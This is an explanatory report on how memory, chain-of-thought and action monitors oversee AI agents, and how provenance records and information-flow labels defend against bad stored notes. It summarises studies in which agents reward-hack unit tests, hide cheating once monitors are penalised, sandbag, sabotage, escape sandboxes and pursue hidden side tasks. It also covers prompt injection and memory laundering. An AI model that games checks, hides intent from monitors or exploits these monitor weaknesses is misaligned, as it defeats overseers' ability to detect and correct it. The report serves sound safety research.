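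With this method, Dahal and colleagues found that their system reused earlier work more than the simpler agent did and, in most settings, produced a correct solution in more runs. But it wasn't consistently better at choosing that solution in the end. An investigator would have had trouble learning this from the controllers' CoTs, which describe what each controller believed about its artifacts, including its mistaken beliefs.

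The paper acknowledges that the graph has gaps. A coding worker can read files that the controller didn't supply, or change files that another worker reads later, and the graph records no link in either case. A link shows only that a worker received an artifact, which the worker may have ignored.

Text memory has other limits for monitoring. A run with 1,200 model calls can produce more text than any person will read, so in practice another model has to search it. An agent that can edit its own memory store can overwrite a note that reflects badly on it, either deliberately or during routine cleanup. And if developers grade notes in training, this creates the same pressure to make them look good that Pachocki describes for messages and other outputs.

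### Memory that people can't read directly

All of the systems above store text. Other forms of memory give a monitor much less:

| Form of memory | What a monitor can read | What it can't tell by reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text files | Every entry, and every change if the harness keeps old versions | Whatever the writer left out |
| Text behind a vector index | Every stored passage | Why the index returned one passage and not another, beyond a similarity score |
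| Vectors that go directly into the model | That the model loaded something, and how large it was | What the memory contains |
| Weights that change between sessions | That the weights changed | What the model learned, and from which session |

People sometimes confuse the second and third rows because both involve vectors. In the second, a vector index uses them only to find a passage, which the model then reads as ordinary text. In the third, the model receives the vectors themselves, much as if they were its own activations, so a text monitor has nothing to read.

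Reasoning is harder still to monitor when an agent learns by changing its weights. If the invoice agent had learned this way on Monday that supplier B was trustworthy, there would be no memory entry to inspect or delete. On Thursday it would be more inclined to pay. Comparing the model's behaviour before and after the update could reveal the change, but only if someone tested it on supplier B.

Learning after deployment is called continual learning. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues use the term broadly, to cover everything from memory features, which are already common, to changes in the weights, which researchers are still working on. They argue that current evaluations treat an AI system as fixed, even though its behaviour can keep changing.

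Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes the same argument about weights. Developers currently freeze a model's weights before evaluating and releasing it, so it learns nothing from its conversations with users. If the weights kept changing after release, the evaluation would describe a model no longer in use. An agent with a memory store already has a milder version of this problem, since its notes keep changing even though its weights don't.

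It is uncertain how soon weight updates will arrive. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that they may be closer than most people assume and points out that much alignment research relies on frozen weights.

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses new safety risks* proposes three rules for safer memory. People should be able to interpret the memories. Users, but not agents, should be able to add or delete them. Memories should be separate from the model's weights, so that someone can remove them. Text files meet the first and third rules. Most of the designs in this section break the second, because the agent or an assisting model manages the memory without asking anyone. Following the second rule would make planted and self-reinforcing notes less likely, but a person would have to approve every note, and an agent that works for days may write hundreds.

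### The "Loss of Oversight" report

UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examines how monitoring could become harder, drawing on a literature review, original analysis and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. It treats memory architectures as one of five sources of evidence for oversight. The others are model behaviour, CoT, the model's internals and training for honesty.

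In a summary on LessWrong, Taylor explains that AI systems currently store memories and communicate with other systems in text, which supports oversight. Future systems might use vector memory or keep updating their weights between sessions, and either could undermine that oversight.

The report rates each possible cause of decline on severity and likelihood. Severity measures how badly the change would damage a given form of oversight, on a four-level scale from low to extremely high. An extremely high rating means the change would substantially compromise that form of oversight and leave no clear fallback. Likelihood is the chance that the problem will reach the listed severity before AI systems fully automate AI research and development. A rating of "likely" means 55–75%. The summary covers only the causes with the highest ratings, and it has a separate heading for changes to memory and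 learning.

A likelihood rating therefore applies to one level of severity. For example, vector memory could be quite likely to appear in a few products but much less likely to replace text in most products. The ratings are also expert judgements about systems that mostly don't exist yet, and the authors don't claim that every interviewee agrees with their conclusions.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces the report, gives four examples of questions on which the experts disagreed. Two are relevant to memory, though none is specifically about it. One is whether architectures that reason in internal vectors will replace models that reason in text. A model that reasons in vectors could save them directly, and translating them into text for storage would be an extra step that might lose information. The other is whether monitoring and controlling actions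 will be enough to prevent harm. This matters more if memory stops being readable, because actions would then be one of the few things a monitor could still check.

The report recommends that developers preserve text-based reasoning and memory where possible and keep logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many properties that make agents monitorable had weakened since May, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

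At least for memory, using text doesn't yet seem to sacrifice much performance. MemoBrain and Meta's system both improved on strong agents while storing everything in words. Developers who use such systems could also archive the original thoughts, tool results and artifacts outside the agent's context window, so that an investigator could read the full record while the agent still works from the short version.

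## How much monitors catch from reasoning, from actions, and from both

To measure how often monitors catch misconduct, researchers set up tasks in which they can confirm misconduct independently. They then compare how much a monitor catches when it reads the agent's reasoning, its actions, or both.

### A coding agent in training

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) compares two monitors of an agent in training. The agent, then OpenAI's most advanced model, had to add features to software so that all the unit tests (small programs that check the code) passed. During training, it discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every task, which were to end the program before all the tests had run and to skip tests. A simple text search could find both afterwards, so the researchers used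 that search to grade the monitors, which were both GPT-4o with the same prompt.

| What the monitor read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning and actions | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Recall is the share of the cheating that the monitor flagged. Precision is the share of its flags that the text search confirmed. The precision figures here are probably too low because the monitors looked for any misbehaviour, while the search covered only these two tricks.

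Baker and colleagues call the better monitor a CoT monitor, but it also read the tool calls and outputs. They were therefore comparing a full-context monitor with an action-only one, and the 35-point difference is the gain from reading the reasoning as well as the actions.

Researchers tested a monitor that read only the chain of thought of a less advanced agent. The agent could edit the unit tests, although its instructions forbade this. A solution counted as cheating if it passed with the agent's changes to the tests but failed once the researchers undid them. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost all the cheating because the agent openly wrote about it.

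The researchers then added the monitor to the reward, so the agent had to pass the tests without triggering it. At first, the agent found more honest solutions and cheated no more than an agent trained without the penalty. But with more training it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. Baker and colleagues point out that such simple cheating could go undetected only because this monitor had no access to the agent's actions.

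A developer can also leave the monitor out of training and use it afterwards to reject suspicious solutions. Baker and colleagues simulated this with up to 32 attempts per task. Midway through training, the agent trained without the penalty often failed to produce any solution that the monitor accepted, but few of the accepted solutions were cheating. The monitor always accepted a solution from the penalised agent, but from about a quarter of the way through training, a growing share of the accepted solutions were cheating.

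### Thirteen evaluations

Baker and colleagues studied one kind of misconduct in one kind of task. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced the intervention, process and outcome-property tests that OpenAI now uses. The tests comprise 13 evaluations across 24 environments, and six of the evaluations give the agent tools.

| Kind of test | Without tools | With tools |
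|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Medical diagnosis with extra patient data; medical diagnosis with the patient's own opinion; judging who is in the wrong in an anecdote; maths and science questions with a hint; deliberate underperformance | Advice to a user whose stored memories mention, for example, their gender |
| Process | Maths; physics | None |
| Outcome-property | None | Hidden side tasks; sabotage of OpenAI's code; scheming; impossible coding tasks; tasks with missing information or broken tools |

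All the outcome-property tests use tools, but neither process test does. So the suite provides much more evidence on whether a monitor can detect an agent's misconduct than on whether it can reconstruct how an agent solved a problem with tools.

### How g-mean² works

Outcome-property tests use g-mean² in its basic form, the share of bad cases flagged times the share of clean cases let through. A monitor that flags each case at random with probability p scores p(1 − p). The highest score possible this way is 0.25, when p is 0.5. Flagging 10% of cases at random scores 0.09.

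Guan and colleagues chose this score because it doesn't depend on how common misconduct is, so researchers can compare two models even if one misbehaves much more often. For example, a monitor that catches 99% of bad cases and lets through 99% of clean ones has a g-mean² of 0.98 no matter how many cases are bad. But the score doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise in practice. Its flags would be right 99% of the time if half of all cases were bad, but only 9% of the time if one case in a thousand were, which means about ten false alarms for every real catch.

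Intervention tests need a different formula because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Guan and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question with four options. The model picks a particular option 25% of the time without a hint, and 85% of the time with a hint pointing to that option. The hint must therefore have caused at least (85 − 25) / 85 = 71% of the hinted answers. Bürger and colleagues calculated the same minimum for the patient's sex. A monitor that attributes at least 71% of the hinted answers to the hint receives the maximum score for detection.

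Suppose it attributes only 60% of them, which gives it 0.60 / 0.71 = 0.85. It must also avoid false alarms in two groups of clean cases. Say it lets through 95% of the runs without a hint and 80% of those in which the model saw the hint but chose another option:

g-mean² = 0.85 × √(0.95 × 0.80) = 0.74

In every run, the researchers tell the monitor that the model received the hint, even when it didn't. Otherwise the monitor could do well just by checking whether the prompt contained the hint.

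Process tests count only correct answers, and the monitor has to find one of the known solution paths in the reasoning. A wrong answer can't serve as a clean case, because the model may have used the right theorem and then made an arithmetic error. Guan and colleagues therefore set the second factor to 1, so a monitor that reports a valid path at random half the time would score 0.5, and one that always reports a valid path would score 1. They check for such monitors separately with examples they wrote by hand. Random flagging can also score above 0.25 on intervention tests, so 0.25 is too low a baseline for an average over the whole suite.

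Intervention scores also had a statistical flaw, which *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected. The evaluations sample each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and drop problems where the intervention showed no positive effect. But if the true effect is zero, about half the problems will still show a positive effect by chance, and the monitor then loses marks for missing an influence that never existed. The new method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is large enough to count and the remaining 40% to calculate the score.

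The correction affects whether researchers can measure trends. Models had seemed to become less monitorable on the underperformance test during one training run. Under the new method, too few problems late in that run show a real effect to report a score.

### Results by what the monitor reads

With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, action-only scores were middling. CoT-only scores were much higher at all levels of reasoning effort, even though the monitor saw no tool calls, tool results or final answers in that setting. Full-context scores were higher still.

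On the outcome-property tests, monitors that read the CoT caught most of the misconduct, and their main weakness was false alarms. The exception was the test with missing information and broken tools, where the agent misbehaves by claiming to have finished a task it couldn't do. Such a claim takes little reasoning, so the CoT sometimes contained no sign of it. Made-up tool results are probably hard to catch for the same reason. Monitorability was also very low for anecdotes, where the question is whether the model sided with the user to please them.

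Longer CoTs tend to be easier to monitor, so OpenAI tried to get more text from models by asking follow-up questions, such as whether the model had meaningfully used the hint. This helped most when the model had reasoned only briefly, and it helped more when the monitor could read the follow-up's CoT as well as its answer. The model still had its original reasoning in context, but an agent whose context has been compacted may no longer have the reasoning it is asked about.

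Monitors also did better when they reasoned for longer, and the extra reasoning helped more when they could read the agent's CoT. This is encouraging for developers who want a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger one.

Guan and colleagues tested whether the suite can detect a loss of monitorability by training two models with rewards that discouraged informative reasoning. A general reward for uninformative CoTs drastically lowered the average score. But a penalty for mentioning three specific topics lowered the score in only one of the 13 evaluations, so a developer who ran just a few could easily miss the loss.

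The advantage of monitoring the CoT also varies between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest CoT monitorability of the models tested but scored relatively well under action-only monitoring. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which might read the reasoning of other OpenAI models unusually well.

METR's early monitorability evaluations, from January 2026, independently tested how much reading an agent's reasoning helps monitors. METR gave agents a main software task and a side task to complete without alerting a monitor, which was given information only about the main task. It set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor falsely flagged 5% of innocent runs. Among runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught 52% on average without access to its reasoning and 80% with it.

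Seeing the reasoning made much less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, but monitors also caught it very often from its actions alone, so the summaries may not explain the smaller difference. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI monitors on the runs that included GPT-5's reasoning, so these results don't show whether OpenAI's monitors have an advantage. METR considers the work preliminary because it used only six main tasks and nine side tasks.

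When monitors couldn't see the reasoning, the more capable ones caught more, but more capable agents also escaped detection more often. The runs that GPT-5 missed as a monitor tended to contain very little visible evidence, such as a short entry in a notes file. Some monitors described the suspicious action correctly but didn't judge it suspicious enough to flag, and showing a monitor more of the run doesn't help with that kind of failure.

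How much an action-only monitor catches also depends on the task. In *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 as a monitor of agents that had a hidden side task but no special strategy for concealing it. On SHADE-Arena, a set of office-like and technical tasks with tools, the action-only monitor had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than guessing. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 6% of the bad runs, while a monitor that could read the reasoning caught 92%. On a second set of tasks, in which agents operate a computer, the action-only monitor had an AUROC of 0.90. Computer commands probably reveal more about a side task than calls to ordinary office tools.

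### GPT-6 Astra

The models in most of these comparisons wrote fairly informative CoTs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in CoT monitorability. The evaluation used the same suite with a few additions, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor. The table compares Astra with Sol when neither model was told to avoid detection.

| What the monitor reads besides the inputs | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
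|---|---|
| CoT | Less monitorable at most CoT lengths, with a smaller gap for long CoTs |
| Actions | More monitorable |
| CoT and actions | Significantly less monitorable at most output lengths |

The main reason for the decline is that Astra writes shorter CoTs and more often leaves them empty or almost empty. In three evaluations, including the hidden side tasks, the gap between the two models largely disappeared among longer CoTs of equal length. Matching for length helps explain the decline, but a deployed monitor has to work with whatever Astra writes. When both models ran at medium reasoning effort, Astra's CoTs were much shorter and it scored lower in almost every environment.

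In two evaluations, the gap remained even for long CoTs. In one of them, the medical test in which the patient suggests a diagnosis, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its CoT looked independent of that opinion. Bürger and colleagues found the same kind of omission in much smaller models.

Astra's better action-only scores are only partly encouraging. In two evaluations, including the medical one, its final answers mentioned the hint or opinion more often, which OpenAI counts as a real improvement. But in one hidden side task, Astra scored better because it was worse than Sol at concealing the violation, not because it was less inclined to conceal it. Another difference comes mainly from two runs in which the monitor misjudged Sol.

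OpenAI also instructed both models to misbehave and, in most cases, to avoid detection. The results depend heavily on what the misconduct leaves in the record.

| Task | CoT-only monitor | Monitor with the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | A specialised monitor missed almost nothing |
| Escape from a sandbox | Missed some of Astra's runs, mostly at low reasoning effort | Missed nothing |
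| Attack on a decoy system | Caught 100% when the prompt didn't mention monitoring, far fewer when it did | Caught 100% |
| Underperformance on questions about dangerous knowledge | Caught under 11% for Astra, nearly 100% for Sol | Caught close to 0% for both |
| Underperformance on coding tasks | Caught 0% for Astra | Caught 2.1% for Astra |

For the two underperformance tasks, the full-record monitor was the first layer of OpenAI's production system, which doesn't look specifically for underperformance. A specialised monitor might have done better. OpenAI still concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming.

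Reading an agent's actions helps a monitor catch sabotage and break-ins, because those actions are suspicious in themselves. Underperformance leaves only a wrong answer, which looks like an honest mistake. The invoice agent's payment to supplier B is more like the wrong answer, because it looks like any other payment. The success of full-context monitors against sabotage therefore doesn't show that they would catch an agent acting on a bad note.

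OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems during a coding task, choosing problems that the model can't solve without a CoT. A full-context monitor that looked for unrelated maths always caught Astra. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs in innocent-looking text, and that the risk is probably limited mostly to misconduct that requires no CoT.

Critics think this inference goes too far, because a harmful task may require written reasoning without requiring any that looks harmful. For example, an agent adding up invoices for a fraudulent payment would write the same sums as one making a legitimate payment. The monitor in the maths test also had information about what kind of thing to look for, and any maths unrelated to the code would have stood out.

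### CoT controllability

Astra also has much more control over what its CoT looks like. OpenAI measures this with CoT-Control, a suite of over 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write the CoT in lower case, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence. The suite includes tool-calling and coding problems, but the system card reports results only for the question-answering sets, which OpenAI found to correlate closely with results for the full suite.

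Longer CoTs are harder to control, so a model that writes little has an advantage. OpenAI therefore compared CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | CoTs that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When researchers introduced the suite in March 2026, models were very poor at following instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as keeping it in lower case, and reinforcement learning made them worse. This low controllability was reassuring, because a model that can't control the case of its reasoning probably can't keep an intention out of it either. Six months later, this reassurance was largely gone for Astra, because its controllability had risen during reinforcement learning.

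UK AISI independently found the same trend. In its tests, Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, and control again declined for longer stretches of reasoning. UK AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was generally understandable, but more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and more likely to contain phrases with no clear meaning.

To evade a monitor, a model must do more than control its CoT. It must also identify what to leave out, complete the task, and avoid being exposed by its actions. UK AISI states that it didn't test whether Astra evades monitors and makes no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

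### OpenAI's explanation and the objections to it

OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on Astra's chain of thought (CoT), and quite confident that architecture changes don't explain the rise in controllability. It found that controllability rose with no-CoT capability, and it is still investigating the causes.

OpenAI released Astra because it considers the model better aligned than Sol. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. It also stresses that the worst monitoring results come from tests where it told the model to evade detection.

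Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) compares the two trends to a seesaw, in which models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. But if monitors produce the flags used to measure safety, the two trends aren't measured independently. A model that reveals less would get fewer flags even if its behaviour stayed the same. Astra's actions did become easier to monitor, so this effect alone can't explain the improvement, but it makes the size of the improvement hard to judge.

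Some critics also doubt that greater capability alone explains the decline. They argue that the decline is larger than earlier trends would suggest, and that reinforcement learning now seems to have the opposite effect on controllability from the one researchers found in March. OpenAI's November study later partly supported their doubts.

OpenAI and its critics also disagree about how urgent the problem is. OpenAI writes that if future models decline similarly, it would soon have much less confidence in detecting many forms of misconduct. It promises not to accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it doesn't specify the limit in the system card. The critics argue that confidence should fall now. The underperformance results support them on that one kind of misconduct, but full-context monitors detect sabotage almost perfectly, which supports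 OpenAI's view that the overall system still works.

### Reading a long record

In a long run, a monitor can also miss evidence that is right in front of it. METR noticed that somewhat weaker monitors, such as GPT-4o, tended to overlook a side task more often when the main task was long. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of organising the reading:

- A single-pass monitor reads the whole run at once. It has all the context but may overlook a crucial detail.
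- A sequential monitor reads one stretch after another and carries its impressions forward, without a final check of whether the whole makes sense.
- A hierarchical monitor summarises each stretch separately and judges the summaries. It can miss a plan whose individual steps all look harmless.
- A hybrid monitor combines the sequential and hierarchical results.

The paper proposes a fifth design, Bayesian Trajectory Monitoring. The monitor first judges the run as a whole, looking only at broad features such as whether the agent drifts away from its goal. It then picks out critical passages and estimates, for each one, how likely it would be if the agent were misbehaving and how likely if it weren't. The final odds are the product:

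Odds of misconduct = odds from the whole run × likelihood ratio of each critical passage

Suppose that, judging by the whole run, the chance of misconduct is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. One passage is twice as likely to appear with misconduct as without it, and another is 1.25 times as likely. The odds become 2/3 × 2 × 1.25 = 1.67, or a probability of 63%. The method assumes a 50% chance of misconduct before seeing the run, which is far too high for most real agents, so the result is better for ranking runs than as a literal probability.

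Huang and colleagues tested the designs on runs that an automated search had made especially hard to detect. The sequential, hierarchical and hybrid monitors improved on a single pass but raised many false alarms. When the researchers allowed only 5% false alarms, the sequential monitor caught nothing on SHADE-Arena. The new design did much better, including with relatively weak monitor models:

| Monitor model | Single pass: AUROC | Single pass: caught at 5% false alarms | Bayesian: AUROC | Bayesian: caught at 5% false alarms |
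|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.42 | 39% | 0.94 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.40 | 26% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.51 | 33% | 0.94 | 73% |

Most of the gain came from reading the run both as a whole and in detail. A simpler version kept both views but rated suspicion directly instead of using the Bayesian formula's likelihood ratios, and it was only 2.0% worse on AUROC and 8.8% worse on the share caught.

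The formula also treats the passages as independent evidence, which is a poor assumption for agents with memory. The monitor might count the invoice agent's notes "supplier B approved" and "paid supplier B, no problems" as two reassuring passages. It would need the source of each note to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

### Memory and separate sessions

UK AISI wanted to test how Astra's abilities affect monitoring when the model works as an agent, but it could complete only four evaluations, all non-agentic. It has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning may become less legible in later turns of a multi-step task. During long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries UK AISI expected from OpenAI's interface were missing, which would seriously handicap any outside monitor that depends on them.

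Judging by their descriptions, none of the evaluations from OpenAI, METR and Huang and colleagues spreads a task over several sessions or varies what the agent itself saved earlier. OpenAI's memory test comes closest. OpenAI wrote fictional memories about a user, with and without details such as gender, and asked the model for advice on matters such as personal finance or fitness. The monitor had to tell whether the detail had changed the advice. This tests whether the effect of stored information is visible in the reasoning, but the agent neither wrote the memories nor had any reason to doubt them. In an experiment with Mythos 5, UK AISI edited an agent's summary of its own work, but it measured whether the agent changed its behaviour, not how well a monitor performed.

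Researchers could adapt an intervention test to stored notes. For the invoice agent, they might run Thursday's session many times both with and without the note "supplier B approved". If the agent paid in 90% of runs with the note and 30% without it (invented figures), at least (90 − 30) / 90 = 67% of the payments in the first group would be due to the note. They could then compare a monitor that reads only Thursday's CoT with one that reads everything from Thursday and one that reads the records of both days.

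The monitor would also have to answer a different question. In OpenAI's intervention tests, it judges whether something influenced the agent. A monitor could get a perfect score by correctly answering that the note did, without noticing that the approval had no basis, and the firm would still pay the wrong account.

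## Tracing an action back to stored information

To judge whether supplier B's approval had any basis, a monitor has to know where the note came from. Thursday's CoT can't show this, because the agent has only the note's three words by then. So the harness has to record the note's origin while the agent works.

### Provenance records

A provenance record logs where a stored item came from and which actions used it later. For the invoice agent's note, it might contain the following:

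| Field | Entry for "supplier B approved" |
|---|---|
| Author | The invoice agent |
| Time and session | Monday, 10:42, supplier check |
| Sources | Register page, failed account comparison, the agent's own reasoning |
| Later reads | Thursday's session, at the start |
| Actions after those reads | Payment to supplier B |

The harness can fill in most of these fields automatically, but it can't easily tell which sources shaped the note. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, compare three ways of finding out:

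- Count every item that the agent had retrieved or received from a tool when it wrote the note. This is cheap but includes items that had no influence.
- Have a second model score each item from 0 to 1 by how much it influenced the note.
- Measure how much attention the agent's model paid to each item, which requires access to the model's internals.

The memory system MemLineage stores these sources and scores with each entry, along with the entry's author, the time, a trust level, and hashes of the original data and the prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It changes if the text changes, so it can confirm that a saved copy is genuine. Nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash, so an investigator who wants to read Monday's context needs a saved copy of it. The record also doesn't list later reads of the entry, so the harness has to log those separately.

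Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that every action an agent executes should have a record of the evidence used, any signs of uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised the action. A field for uncertainty would have helped here, because the agent said "probably" on Monday but left that word out of the note.

### Versions and replay

If the agent can edit its notes, the harness also has to keep the old versions. Suppose the agent originally wrote "supplier B approved, account unconfirmed" and shortened the note during a cleanup on Wednesday. Comparing the two versions would show that the cleanup removed "account unconfirmed", and the provenance record would identify the session in which the agent made the change.

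*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of threats to coding agents, recommends version history and rollback for agent memory, as in databases. Rollback restores an earlier version after someone finds a bad entry, but it becomes harder once the agent has passed the entry to other agents, because they have their own copies.

Saved versions also make replay possible. To replay Thursday's payment, the harness restores the prompt, the version of the memory store that the agent read, the model version and the sampling settings. It must return the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again, or the replay would pay the supplier twice. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent may act differently in the replay. If it makes a new tool call, the harness has no recorded result to return, and someone has to simulate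 one.

### The backward trace

With these records, an investigator or a monitoring program can work backwards from any action:

1. Restore everything that was in the agent's context when it acted.
2. Sort the items by origin. Stop at user input, tool results and conclusions that the model drew itself, and write down where each branch ended.
3. For each stored item, find the write that created the version the agent read.
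4. Restore the context at the time of that write and return to step 2.
5. Finish when there are no stored items left to follow, skipping any that the trace has already covered.

Skipping writes that have already been examined keeps the trace manageable. If every context contained 20 stored items, going back three sessions could produce 20³ = 8,000 paths, but many of them would lead to the same notes. With repeats skipped, the trace examines at most as many writes as the store has received.

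A trace can safely stop at a tool result only if the result came from outside the agent. If a script read a file that the agent wrote last month, the trace has to continue back through that file.

For Thursday's payment, the trace gives the following results:

| Item in Thursday's context | Where it leads | Where the trace stops |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pay invoices | The firm's standing instructions | User input |
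| Total amount | The script and supplier B's invoices | Tool results |
| "Supplier B approved" | Monday's write and its context | Register page, failed account comparison, and the model's inference that the supplier had probably changed banks |

Unlike Thursday's CoT, the trace shows that the agent had compared the bank accounts, that they didn't match, and that it approved the supplier on a guess. A monitor could hold the payment for these reasons.

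The later note "paid supplier B, no problems" leads back to the same guess, so a monitor that can see the trace won't count it as separate evidence. If someone had planted the approval on the supplier's website, the trace would end at that website.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. A backward trace finds possible influences, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence justifies the action. The failed account comparison, for example, was in Monday's context but counted against the approval. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from sources to final action, so it is unclear how reliable such traces are in practice.

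### Information-flow labels

A backward trace explains an action afterwards. Information-flow labels use some of the same information to stop an action before it happens. The harness marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent derives from it inherits the mark:

Label of the result = the most restrictive label among its inputs

If an agent summarises a trusted contract and an untrusted email together, the summary is untrusted. Secrecy labels work similarly. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

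Before each tool call, ordinary code outside the model compares the labels with a policy. The policy might allow a payment only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. Researchers developed these systems mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Because the check doesn't rely on the model's judgment, an attacker can't get the payment approved by persuading the model.

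In the simplest design, one untrusted email makes the agent's whole context untrusted, so a person has to approve every later payment. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, reduce this problem by hiding untrusted tool results in variables. The main model sees only the variable's name, such as "email_1", which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. A second model that has no tools can read the email and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no.

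The two systems differ when the agent needs a variable's contents to decide what to do next. CaMeL's plan can't depend on tool results that arrive during the run, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). FIDES lets the agent open the variable, but the agent's context then becomes untrusted.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. FIDES stopped every injection when it enforced appropriate policies. Some practical attacks succeeded when the policy checks were switched off, so hiding data in variables was not enough by itself to stop them all.

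These systems can make agents less useful. Kolluri and colleagues report that label-based defences had lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But they argue that the usual comparison is unfair, because the undefended agent would need a person to approve its consequential actions in real use. They therefore counted the tasks that agents completed without any approval, and the approvals that agents needed across all completed tasks. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

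| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia, a system built on FIDES, tells the agent about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If a harmless email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

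The guarantee holds only if the labels and policies are correct and the user, the main model and the tools are trustworthy. It doesn't cover a model's honest mistakes. In the invoice example, the agent based its approval on the public register and its own reasoning. If the firm labels the register as trusted, the note is also labeled as trusted, even though it rests on a guess. Because the invoices come from the supplier, a strict policy would still send the payment to a person. But it would do the same for every other supplier's payment, so the person would have no reason to look closely at this one. A separate label for the model's own inferences might help, if the harness could tell them apart from facts the model copied.

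### Keeping labels in memory

Labels protect later sessions only if the memory store keeps them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) therefore proposes labeling memory writes and retrieval results as well as tool outputs. Without these labels, content from an untrusted web page can later be treated as trusted, because the agent saves its summary of the page under its own name.

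Ouyang and Hou call this laundering. In their test, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and retrieved the summary in the next. Cryptographic signatures didn't help, because the summary had a valid signature. MemLineage kept the summary linked to the vendor's document and blocked the resulting email. In live tests with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent tried to send the email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

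MemLineage gives each new entry the riskiest label among the sources whose influence score exceeds a threshold. This prevents a barely relevant web page from marking every note, but it can also lose a mark that matters. Suppose that an agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries, and that the first influence score is 0.9 and each later score is 0.7 times the one before:

Score at step K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

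The score is 0.44 at the third summary and 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the third summary is still untrusted, but the fifth becomes trusted because none of its sources counts any more. Ouyang and Hou also show that the label disappears if the agent saves a note without declaring its source and the harness hasn't logged a recent retrieval. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on notes without sources but also blocks legitimate reminders that the user saved directly.

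The record-keeping takes little time. A write takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries takes about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for a typical call to a large model. These figures don't include the time a second model takes to score each source, which adds a small model call to every write.

Systems can also mark too much information as untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that if every item in a session inherits the session's least trusted label, a single web excerpt makes the whole session's memory untrusted. Labels on individual items are more usable but can miss a source, particularly if an attacker writes text that obscures where the information came from.

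Ouyang and Hou simulated 13 legitimate actions in which the agent had both trusted and untrusted information in its context. A rule that rejected any untrusted context blocked all 13. A rule that checked where each argument of the tool call came from allowed 9 and still blocked every value the attacker supplied. The second rule could also replace an attacker's account number with the one from a trusted bill.

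Such a rule would work well for the invoice agent. If the firm required the account number to come from a verified list of suppliers, the system would refuse the payment to supplier B, whatever the note contained. This would catch the mistake without anyone needing to work out how the agent reasoned on Monday.

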